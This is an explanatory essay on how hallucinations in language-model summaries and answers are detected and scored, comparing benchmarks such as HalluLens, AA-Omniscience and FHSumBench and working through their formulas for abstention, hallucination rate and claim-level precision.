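Tang and colleagues used two-way labels because contradictions were rare in their benchmark, and Si and colleagues did so because existing data sets don't agree on finer categories. Using a separate probability for contradiction doesn't necessarily improve detection either. When Laban and colleagues added it to the trained version of SummaC, balanced accuracy fell from 74.4 to 74.0 percent with their best entailment model and rose by up to one percentage point with two others.

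To identify the kind of error, one can use a detector that takes little compute to find unsupported claims, then check whether the source contradicts each one. A person or a language model can do this second check with the relevant passages in view. For the claim about underground parking, the checker also has to make sure that no other part of the article mentions parking, because the detector would label the claim "unsupported" even if it had simply missed the right passage.

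## Checking a text against facts about the world

A user who asks a chatbot about voting rules usually supplies no document, so there is no source to compare the answer with. Whoever checks the answer has to choose an authority, find the relevant passage and check that it is current. Experts may also disagree, or the right answer may depend on where the user lives.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) shows that ordinary questions raise these problems. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff judged whether the replies were factually accurate, current, consistent and balanced, and whether they gave good sources and admitted uncertainty.

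Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that surround the more sensitive topics. (Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when asked to assess false claims directly.) But some answers presented an old policy or figure as current, and several presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A checker can't label such a statement true or false without knowing which place the user meant. Twenty-two questions about one country can't give a general error rate, but the answers show that a checker needs to record a date and a place along with the authority.

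### Short questions with one answer

Most tests avoid these difficulties by asking only questions that have one short, settled answer. The best-known example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. People wrote its questions, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Checking is easy because someone has already chosen the authority and looked up the answer.

PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer test in HalluLens, uses a language model to write new questions from Wikipedia for each round of testing, so that models can't have memorised them. The questions include who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 and who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". To cover both familiar and obscure topics, Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels of estimated familiarity, based on how central each page is in the site's network of links.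 They drew 500 pages from each level to get 5,000 questions.

Automation introduces some errors. In a sample the researchers examined, 97.2 percent of the reference answers were right, and the model that graded replies for correctness was 95.6 percent accurate. Mistakes on this scale hardly matter when a model fails half of the questions, but they would matter a good deal for a model that was wrong only 5 percent of the time, because many of its apparent errors might be mistakes in the reference answers or the grading.

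*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is harder and more specialised. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program generates the questions from authoritative publications, then revises or removes those that have more than one possible answer. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program revised it into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about how much copper a certain mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound.

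A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted if the model writes that it would need to check a reliable source to be certain.

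Unlike HalluLens, AA-Omniscience measures factual errors, so a wrong answer counts against a model even if the model learned it in training.

### How abstentions change the score

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain, and a test's ranking of models depends heavily on how it treats the two. PreciseWikiQA reports how often a model refuses to answer and how often it is wrong when it does answer. The share of all questions that it answers correctly follows from these:

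correct share = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − error rate among attempts)

Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 4.13 percent of questions and was wrong on 45.15 percent of those it attempted. Llama 3.1 405B refused 56.77 percent and was wrong on 26.84 percent of its attempts.

GPT-4o: (1 − 0.0413) × (1 − 0.4515) = 0.526

Llama 3.1 405B: (1 − 0.5677) × (1 − 0.2684) = 0.316

Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o would answer 526 correctly and 433 wrongly, and refuse 41. Llama would answer 316 correctly and 116 wrongly, and refuse 568. GPT-4o would give many more right answers, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones.

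AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate differently. It takes all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and asks what share of them it answered wrongly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

PreciseWikiQA has no category for partially correct answers, so only wrong answers and refusals remain:

GPT-4o: 433 ÷ (433 + 41) = 91 percent

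Llama 3.1 405B: 116 ÷ (116 + 568) = 17 percent

The same replies therefore give GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 45 or 91 percent, and Llama a rate of 27 or 17 percent, depending on the calculation. The table adds three models from the same experiment, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two. The models all date from 2024, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about current systems.

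| Model | Refused (%) | Wrong, among attempts (%) | Correct, among all questions (%) | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly (%) | Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 91 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 67 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 17 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 30 | −5.4 |
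| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 9 | 0.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience definition, 9 percent, because it refuses five questions out of six. When it does answer, it is wrong 48 percent of the time. The 9 percent fairly describes how the model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it would badly mislead a user who took it as the chance that a given answer is wrong.

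The error rate among attempts is more useful for that user, but a model can lower it by attempting only easy questions. The share of all questions answered correctly doesn't have this problem, but a wrong answer lowers it no more than an admission of ignorance does.

The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20 percent. If its developer then trains it to answer 30 of the declined questions correctly, it still gives the same 10 wrong answers but declines only 10 questions, so its rate rises to 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percent.

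Researchers also disagree about whether abstaining is a fault. Bang and colleagues call abstentions "false refusals" because they assume that the answers were in the training data and that an ideal model would know them. Jackson and colleagues treat abstaining as neutral and instruct the model to answer only if it is confident. That instruction alone could change a model's refusal rate, so the percentages in the table above shouldn't be compared with those on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard.

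### Why counting only correct answers teaches guessing

Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem explains why a model makes false statements after its first stage of training, argue that these errors survive later training because of how models are tested. Most widely used benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns it *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right raises the expected score, so developers who use these scores to choose among versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess.

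A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50 percent, and with a penalty of nine points, when it is above 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question, so that the model can adjust its caution to the test. They want mainstream benchmarks changed in this way, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't offset the many others that reward guessing.

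AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of one point. Its main score is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that answers as many questions wrongly as correctly gets zero. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher than GPT-4o in the last column of the HalluLens table, which uses the same formula, but GPT-4o would be ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about two-thirds of a point. A user who can easily verify the answers might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, whereas someone who has to act on them without checking would want a penalty well above one point.

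A model that declined every question would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in the first results Jackson and colleagues published. They consider this a minor limitation because no real model came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 percent.

Those first results, from November 2025, fit the argument about guessing. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent each. But of the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81 percent and Grok 4 to 64 percent, even though both had instructions to abstain unless they were confident. One would expect this from models whose developers had rewarded accuracy alone, but the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't establish the cause.

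Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate, 26 percent, with an accuracy of 16 percent. Jackson and colleagues put it among the more reliable models. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, about 58 percent were wrong, close to the figure of about 56 percent for GPT-5. Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, which would be useful in a system that could pass the question to a search engine.

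### The latest AA-Omniscience results

Scores on the original 6,000 questions rose quickly. The best model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard, 1 percent. By definition, this means it avoided a wrong answer on about 99 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

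In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm says it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that had been public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse. Models do about equally well on the questions that are now public and those still private, which suggests that few benefit from having seen the public ones.

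Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the leaders on each measure:

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort |
| Accuracy | 79 percent | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort |
| Hallucination rate | 4 percent | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort |

Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, also has a hallucination rate of 4 percent after rounding.

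If the net score is still the correct share minus the incorrect share, Fable 5.2 answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 percent unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate is then 12 ÷ 21, or roughly 57 percent. So the model with the best net score gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but those questions were only about a fifth of the total, and about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

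Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort is much more cautious. It isn't among the top three, so its net score must be 64 or lower. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have failed to answer at least a third of the questions correctly. Whether that is better than Fable's performance depends, again, on how bad a wrong answer is.

Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon conflict. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) reports 11 percent at high effort. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reports 4.2 percent on version 1.1 of the test, which matches the leaderboard's 4 percent at medium effort. Both figures are probably right, but for different effort settings. Reports of a hallucination rate should therefore include both the effort setting and the test version.

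The figure 4.2 percent also appeared in OpenAI's announcement of a different model, GPT-6 Astra, as the model's hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) found that the company changed it to 2 percent within about three hours, and lowered the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the models' performance. These rates come from a different measurement and are not comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates.

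These percentages don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in everyday use. The test is meant to contain only questions that take an expert to answer, and its designers tried candidate questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models also had to answer from memory, without a search engine. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even when a model can search, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and one that overestimates its knowledge may not search at all. That is a good reason to measure memory, but a search could still correct many of the errors the test records.

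### Questions about things that do not exist

A checker can judge answers to some questions without looking anything up, because the questions are about things that don't exist. HalluLens includes requests for information about invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses and products, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO". Any description of the animal or the printer must be made up, so the only acceptable response is to admit not knowing about it or to doubt that it exists.

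Bang and colleagues score this test by the false acceptance rate, the share of such requests that a model answers as if the thing were real. They make some names by mixing parts of existing ones, as with the animal. A fixed list of known species is enough to confirm that a made-up species name is unused. They searched the web for shop and product names, but these are less certain to stay unused, because somebody could open a shop with that name the following year. As with any other fact, the checker needs to know when someone last confirmed that the name was unused.

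A model can pass this test by refusing every question. A model like Llama 3.1 8B, which declined 83 percent of the answerable questions, might look very careful here even if it is bad at telling real things from invented ones. A low false acceptance rate is impressive only if the model also answers questions about real things, so the two tests need to be read together.

### Long answers

Most replies contain many claims, and there is rarely a reference answer to compare them with. FActScore (2023) splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) has a language model search the web for evidence about each claim. LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, uses similar steps but searches only Wikipedia.

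Splitting a text into claims can lose information, as it can when checking a summary. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which has "a similar chrysanthemum design, but it is smaller and placed on a white background", and is also square. They split this into three claims, that the flag has a chrysanthemum design, that its background is white and that it is square. None of these says that the design is smaller, so checking them would not reveal an error in that detail.

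Finding the evidence is the harder step. LongWiki selects Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the question, then splits them into 256-token passages to compare with the claims. Searching the whole web would find more evidence, some of it newer, so it is better for checking factual accuracy. Bang and colleagues avoid it because recent web pages don't reliably show what models learned in training.

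As with a summary, the simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which these tests call *precision*. A model can achieve high precision by writing a single safe sentence. SAFE therefore adds *recall at K*, which rewards an answer for containing up to K supported claims:

recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

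LongWiki sets K at 32. If an answer makes 10 claims and 9 are supported, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 9 ÷ 32, or 0.28, and its F1 is 0.43. If a longer answer makes 40 claims and 30 are supported, its precision is lower, at 0.75, but its recall is 0.94 and its F1 is 0.83. The longer answer scores almost twice as high, even though it contains ten unsupported claims and the shorter one contains only one.

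That would be a strange result for a user who wanted a brief, reliable reply. Recall at K also differs from ordinary recall because nobody has listed the facts that a complete answer should contain. An answer with thirty-two supported claims about minor details gets a perfect recall score even if it omits the main point. A checker who cares mostly about false statements should look at precision and the number of unsupported claims, and use F1 only where longer answers are better.

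The choice affected the ranking of real models too. Bang and colleagues gave the same models 250 prompts, such as one asking for the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. These are averages over the prompts, in percent:

| Model | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 84.9 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.0 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
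| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9 | 74.4 | 62.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.1 | 66.9 | 47.8 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision of the 13 models tested, but its answers contained fewer supported claims than those of Llama 3.1 405B, and its F1 score was lower. GPT-4o led on all three measures, yet on average 29 percent of its claims had no support in the Wikipedia passages. Some of those claims were presumably true, since their support could have been on a page that the search missed or outside Wikipedia.

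Llama 3.1 405B also did the splitting and the final verification, so it evaluated its own answers as well as the other models'. It didn't rank first, so any bias toward its own answers didn't determine the top place, but a different evaluator could have changed the smaller gaps between models.

Models refused short questions far more often than requests for long answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83 percent of the short questions but 23 percent of the LongWiki prompts, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 64 percent and 9 percent. Part of the difference comes from the topics, because LongWiki leaves out the more obscure half of the Wikipedia pages. But a long answer also lets a model start with facts it can state reliably and add doubtful details later, while a short question forces it to answer or refuse. A refusal rate that counts only whole replies doesn't measure whether the model left out any of those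 doubtful details.

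## Telling the two kinds apart in one summary

To tell which kind of error a summary contains, a reader has to check it against both the article and real-world facts, and the order of the two checks matters.

### Source first, then the world

The checker first compares every claim with the source and sets aside those the source supports. The checker then looks up each remaining claim in an outside authority and finds it true, false or impossible to verify.

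*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives two summaries of an article about a woman charged with murder after the death of a child in Belfast. One summary calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" and the other calls it "a city in America". The article contains neither description, so the summaries differ only in the second check.

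| Claim | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman faces a murder charge | Yes | Not checked | Faithful |
| Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom | No | Yes | Unsupported addition, true (a factual hallucination) |
| Belfast is a city in America | No | No | Unsupported addition, false (a factual error) |

If the checker had started with an encyclopedia, the claim about the United Kingdom would have passed at once, and nobody would have compared it with the article. Most readers know where Belfast is and would hardly notice that this isn't in the article.

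The second check still needs the article, because names are ambiguous. There is a Belfast in Maine, so "a city in America" is true of a different Belfast. The article's date matters too. Qi and colleagues mention text from 2016, before Donald Trump became president, and a later reference entry that describes him as the 45th president. A summary of a 2016 article that used this description would be wrong for the time of the article, even though it matches the encyclopedia.

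Qi and colleagues label a whole summary by its worst claim. A summary with any false addition is a "non-factual hallucination", and one whose additions are all true is a "factual hallucination". This is simple, but it doesn't show how many additions there are, so a checker should also keep the label for each claim.

### Predicting which additions are true

You can look up Belfast in a few seconds, but checking thousands of names this way is slow. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) tried to predict the results of both checks without looking anything up.

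The researchers took 800 summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time, of BBC articles from XSum. They extracted 2,838 named entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, from the summaries. Two of the researchers and three graduate students then ran both checks by hand, using sources such as Wikipedia and Google for the second.

| Label | Entities | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
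| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7 |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5 |
| False or unverifiable addition | 421 | 14.8 |
| Detail from the article, misused | 55 | 1.9 |

In one of the true additions, the summary says "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article says only "Mr Juncker". In one of the false additions, BART invented a café name, "Waverley". The last group includes a summary that places a power station in Swansea, but in the article Swansea is where a man comes from.

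The prediction works by filling gaps. A program removes an entity from the summary and asks a language model how probable that entity is as the missing text, first without the article and then with it:

prior probability = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior probability = P(entity | rest of the summary, article)

If the entity has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities, computing each one given the tokens before it.

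An article about Mr Juncker speaking to the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" more probable even though it never gives his first name, because the model's training data included the full name in similar articles. But if an article leaves a café unnamed, nothing in it makes "Waverley" more likely than any other name. False additions therefore tend to have low prior and posterior probabilities. Supported entities and true additions both tend to have a high posterior probability, so Cao and colleagues added a third feature, whether the entity appears in the article, to separate them.

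A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicts each entity's label. It treats the entity as a point positioned by the three features, finds the 20 closest labelled entities, and assigns the most common label among them. Cao and colleagues built one classifier to predict whether an entity was hallucinated and another to predict whether it was true. They left out the 55 misused details.

On the entities set aside for testing, the first classifier was 93.1 percent accurate, only slightly more accurate than simply searching the article for the entity, at 92.9 percent. The probabilities were more useful for judging truth, where the classifier scored 91.0 percent and the simple search 81.3 percent. But about 85 percent of the labelled entities were true, so a program that called every entity true would have scored about 85 percent.

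The results for each label are more informative. When the classifier had to choose between all three labels, it correctly identified 56 percent of the false additions, and 61 percent of the entities it labelled as true additions were labelled correctly.

The method uses a name's familiarity in its context as an imperfect stand-in for truth. When Cao and colleagues switched to a gap-filling model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, many of the true additions had a very low posterior probability, evidently because the original model had learned those facts from XSum. The method could therefore misclassify a recent appointment as false if the model's training data didn't include it, or a mistake as true if many articles repeated it.

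### Half true or mostly false?

Cao and colleagues concluded that 441 of 862 hallucinated entities, just over half, were true. In the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues, however, about 93 percent of the hallucinated summaries failed the check for truth. Both studies used BBC articles, but several differences between them raise the second figure.

One difference is that BART was first trained on a large general collection of text, whereas only one of the earlier systems, BertS2S, was. But this can't be the whole explanation, because few of BertS2S's hallucinated summaries were true.

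The studies also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries and required all three annotators to agree that a summary was true. If each addition independently has a 50% chance of being true, only a quarter of summaries with two additions will be entirely true, and an eighth of those with three.

Cao and colleagues looked only at entities, so their count leaves out wrong verbs and relations. It would miss a summary that gets every name right but says a party leader won an election when he only stood in it. Adding the 55 misused details to the total brings the true share down from 51 to 48 percent, so "more than half" depends on leaving them out. But the annotators counted as false any entity they couldn't verify, which lowers the true share.

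The two results are therefore compatible. An unsupported name in one of BART's summaries was about as likely to be false as true, but a summary containing unsupported material was much less likely to be entirely correct.

### When the judge already knows the answer

A language model seems well suited to telling the two kinds apart because it can read the article and was also trained on a great deal of information about the world. Qi and colleagues tested this with FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 news summaries. Of these, 501 contain a true addition, 410 contain a false one and 425 are supposed to contain neither.

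A program made the additions by finding an entity in a correct summary and inserting a short description from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For a true addition it used the entity's own description, as in "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", and for a false one it used the description of something else. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful and whether it was factual.

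The best F1 score on these summaries was about 0.50. The classifier from Cao and colleagues scored 0.32, the same as random guessing.

The published scores probably understate how well the language models did. GPT-4o's recall with a plain prompt is 0.465, which is the sum of its accuracies on the three classes divided by four. The random baseline's recall is the sum of its accuracies divided by three. GPT-4o's sum was probably divided by four because two yes-or-no answers allow a fourth result, "faithful but false", though this is not the correct label for any of the summaries. Dividing by three throughout would raise the best F1 to about 0.67.

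The accuracies for each class avoid this problem. These are GPT-4o's, in percent:

| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| Plain prompt | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 22 | 94 | 73 |
| Background facts added to the prompt | 25 | 97 | 68 |
| Article and background facts searched together | 48 | 83 | 48 |
| Article searched first, then background facts | 44 | 83 | 65 |

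True additions were the hardest class for every method except one, which found them as hard as summaries with no addition. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy on true additions to below chance. Larger models didn't necessarily do better. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5 72B recognised 18 percent of the true additions, while the 14B version recognised 41 percent.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes GPT-4o made on true additions when reasoning step by step. In 19, it reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the added description came from the article. In nine, it called a true addition false for lack of evidence, and in two its reasoning went wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a similar problem in question answering, where a judge's own beliefs can conflict with the reference answer it is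 supposed to use.

In one case, an article describes a study of family health in Scotland, and the summary adds that Scotland is a "home nation of the United Kingdom". When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it labelled the phrase factual but irrelevant, then wrongly labelled the summary faithful. With the plain prompt, it labelled the same summary both unfaithful and false. It gave the correct label, unfaithful but factual, only when the researchers split the summary into claims and retrieved evidence for each.

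The method in the last row of the table is close to the two-step procedure. The program looks for evidence in the article, works out what is missing, and then searches for background facts. This corrected 11 of the 19 cases in which GPT-4o had missed the addition. But the average of the three columns rose only from 62 percent with the plain prompt to 64 percent with this method, so the method mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

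Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the background facts as encyclopedia-style entries, because Wikipedia's entries matched only 55 percent of the entities. In a sample of 50 of the GPT-4o entries, 94 percent were accurate. When GPT-4o was also the judge, it was checking claims against entries it had written from its own memory, not against an independent source.

The inserted descriptions are easier to spot than most real hallucinations. Summaries with an addition average 27 to 29 words and those without one average 20, so length itself is a clue. Some of the "clean" summaries may contain true additions, because Qi and colleagues built part of the set from Cao's data and mention removing only the false ones. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But models that know more won't necessarily be less likely to accept a claim the article doesn't support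 because they know it is true, so a prompt should ask for the sentence in the article that supports each claim before it asks whether the claim is true.

### A faithful summary of a false source

Qi and colleagues left out one combination, a summary that is faithful but false. They assumed the news articles were accurate, in which case a faithful summary can't be false. A checker who follows the two-step procedure and looks up only unsupported claims makes the same assumption about the source. Someone who will rely on the summary for facts should also look up the supported claims, or at least the important ones.

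Attribution can solve part of the problem. If an article wrongly says a company was founded in 2001, the summary "The article dates the company to 2001" is both faithful and true. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) go further in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, arguing that a model should recognise when its prompt conflicts with its memory and point to the information in dispute.

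Researchers deliberately give models false texts to see how they respond. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) started with about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models were prompted to use "only the information provided in the context".

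Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly. With the false text, it gave the text's answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People given a sample of the same task found that answer 95 percent of the time, so the texts weren't hard to understand. This doesn't show that GPT-4o would correct a false article when summarising it, because the task listed the true answer among the options, and a summariser has no options to choose from.

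A newer test, in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It put each question to 39 models twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a text that lacks it. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly with the first text and abstains with the second. Gemma 4 31B passed 70.7 percent of one group of pairs when the text agreed with the facts, but only 34.8 percent when the text was altered to contradict them.

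Another of their measures, which counts only whether the model answered and abstained at the right times, whatever the answer was, helps explain the drop. On that measure, Gemma fell only from 75.7 to 69.7 percent. So the false texts had little effect on whether Gemma answered, but they often led it to give a different answer from the one in the text.

The pairs also expose true additions. When the necessary information is missing and the model still gives the correct answer, it has probably used its memory. Zhang, Peng and colleagues call this "internal knowledge leakage". It is the question-answering equivalent of adding Belfast's location to a summary, and an ordinary accuracy test would mark the answer correct.

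### Why other tests find the opposite

Some models have the opposite fault and accept almost anything. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments and the clinical trials that answer them. They replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison, so a trial might report the benefits of a bowling ball, a SIM card or mustard gas.

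All nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. They could choose "uncertain", and did so more often when the researchers asked the question without the trials. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, inserting the false treatments raised each model's use of "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model reasoned that cocaine did not belong in an HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some kind of flat, absorbable material.

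These answers are mostly correct under the rule for faithfulness, since they report what is in the trials. Mo and colleagues think the models give faithfulness too much weight, though they don't claim to know where it should give way to safety. A doctor summarising such a trial would report its result and add that something must be wrong with the paper.

Earlier research is just as divided. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept to their memorised answer 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues used a fluent text written to support the false answer, and models followed it 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. This fits what Fouilhé and colleagues found when they replaced a single false sentence with a longer passage.

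Quality can't be the only factor, because FaithEval's false texts are fluent too and GPT-4o often rejected them. FaithEval contradicts basic facts taught in school and lists the true answer as an option, whereas a model that rejected the trials in the medical test could only choose "uncertain". The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a source text is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is in dispute. This is a problem for news summaries, because the article is likely to be more recent than the model's training data.

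A model can also depart from a false source without replacing the source's answer, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has categories for these smaller changes. If the source says a study "confirmed" a result, the output may say the study "claims" it, or insert a word such as "falsely" or "debunked". A reader might welcome the warning but would wrongly believe that the source expressed doubt. A checker who compares only names and numbers would miss both changes.

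When a prompt contains sources of mixed quality, a checker also needs to know which of them counts as the source, because every claim in the summary could have support somewhere in the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarise a reliable source, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, alongside a Reddit post, with instructions to ignore unreliable sources. A language model then judged whether the post had influenced the summary. For GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found influence in 57 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and the reliable source.

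Developers may eventually be able to set this preference for each task. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting a model's internal activity along a single direction can push it towards the text or its memory. The same adjustment worked when the information came from retrieved documents. Someone would still have to decide which way to push the model, and a summary of a forged trial has to report the text faithfully but also convey doubt about it.

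### Are true additions acceptable?

Like Maynez and colleagues, Cao and colleagues accept true additions, arguing that hallucinations "are not always undesirable". Mr Juncker's title, for example, helps a reader who doesn't follow European politics. Treating every addition as an error would encourage developers to build systems that copy the article without filling its gaps.

They also tried to discourage only the false additions by penalising a summarisation model, during training, for entities that their classifier labelled false. The share of entities labelled true rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, and the share labelled true additions rose from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. They used the same classifier for the penalty and the final figures, so the figures probably overstate the improvement, though two separate measures of faithfulness also improved slightly.

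The opposite view is that a summary should contain only what its document contains. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) applies this rule and counts as an error any fact, opinion or bias that can't be confirmed from the document. One reason for a strict rule is that a lenient one requires fact-checking every addition, since nearly half of the additions in BART's summaries were false or unverifiable.

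A second reason applies even if every addition is true. If a summary of a witness statement adds the correct time of a robbery, the reader will think the witness gave it and so have a false belief about the evidence. Additions can also go out of date, as the example of Trump's presidency shows, while a description of what the article says stays true.

The disagreement is largely about what the reader wants from the summary. Supporters of true additions mostly have in mind someone who wants to understand the day's news, for whom adding Juncker's title is helpful and harmless. Supporters of the strict rule mostly think of readers who have to know what a contract or a statement contains and can't accept even a correct addition. A test can serve both kinds of reader by reporting true additions separately. FaithBench partly does this by labelling hallucinations "benign" if a reader would accept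 them.

A summary could also mark its additions with square brackets, as newspapers do when they add an explanatory word to a quotation. "[European Commission President Jean-Claude] Juncker" gives the reader the background and shows that it isn't from the article. But the model would have to identify its additions, which is difficult. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge finished summaries, it recognised fewer than half of the true additions with any method they tried.

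## Signs of error in repeated answers and inside the model

Some detectors need neither the source nor an outside authority. They use the model's answers to the same question, asked several times, or the numbers it computes while generating text. Cao and colleagues' probabilities for names partly belong in this group, since an invented name tends to be improbable. These detectors measure something close to the model's uncertainty, so they can find an error only if the model is less certain when it makes one.

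### Asking the same question again

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong, even without knowing the right one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea:

1. The model writes its main answer, with no randomness in the choice of words.
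2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times, now with random sampling.
3. A language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the main answer. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5.
4. The sentence's score is the average of the 20 results.

A score near 1 means that almost none of the samples support the sentence. A version that uses less compute replaces the judge with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and averages these probabilities across the samples.

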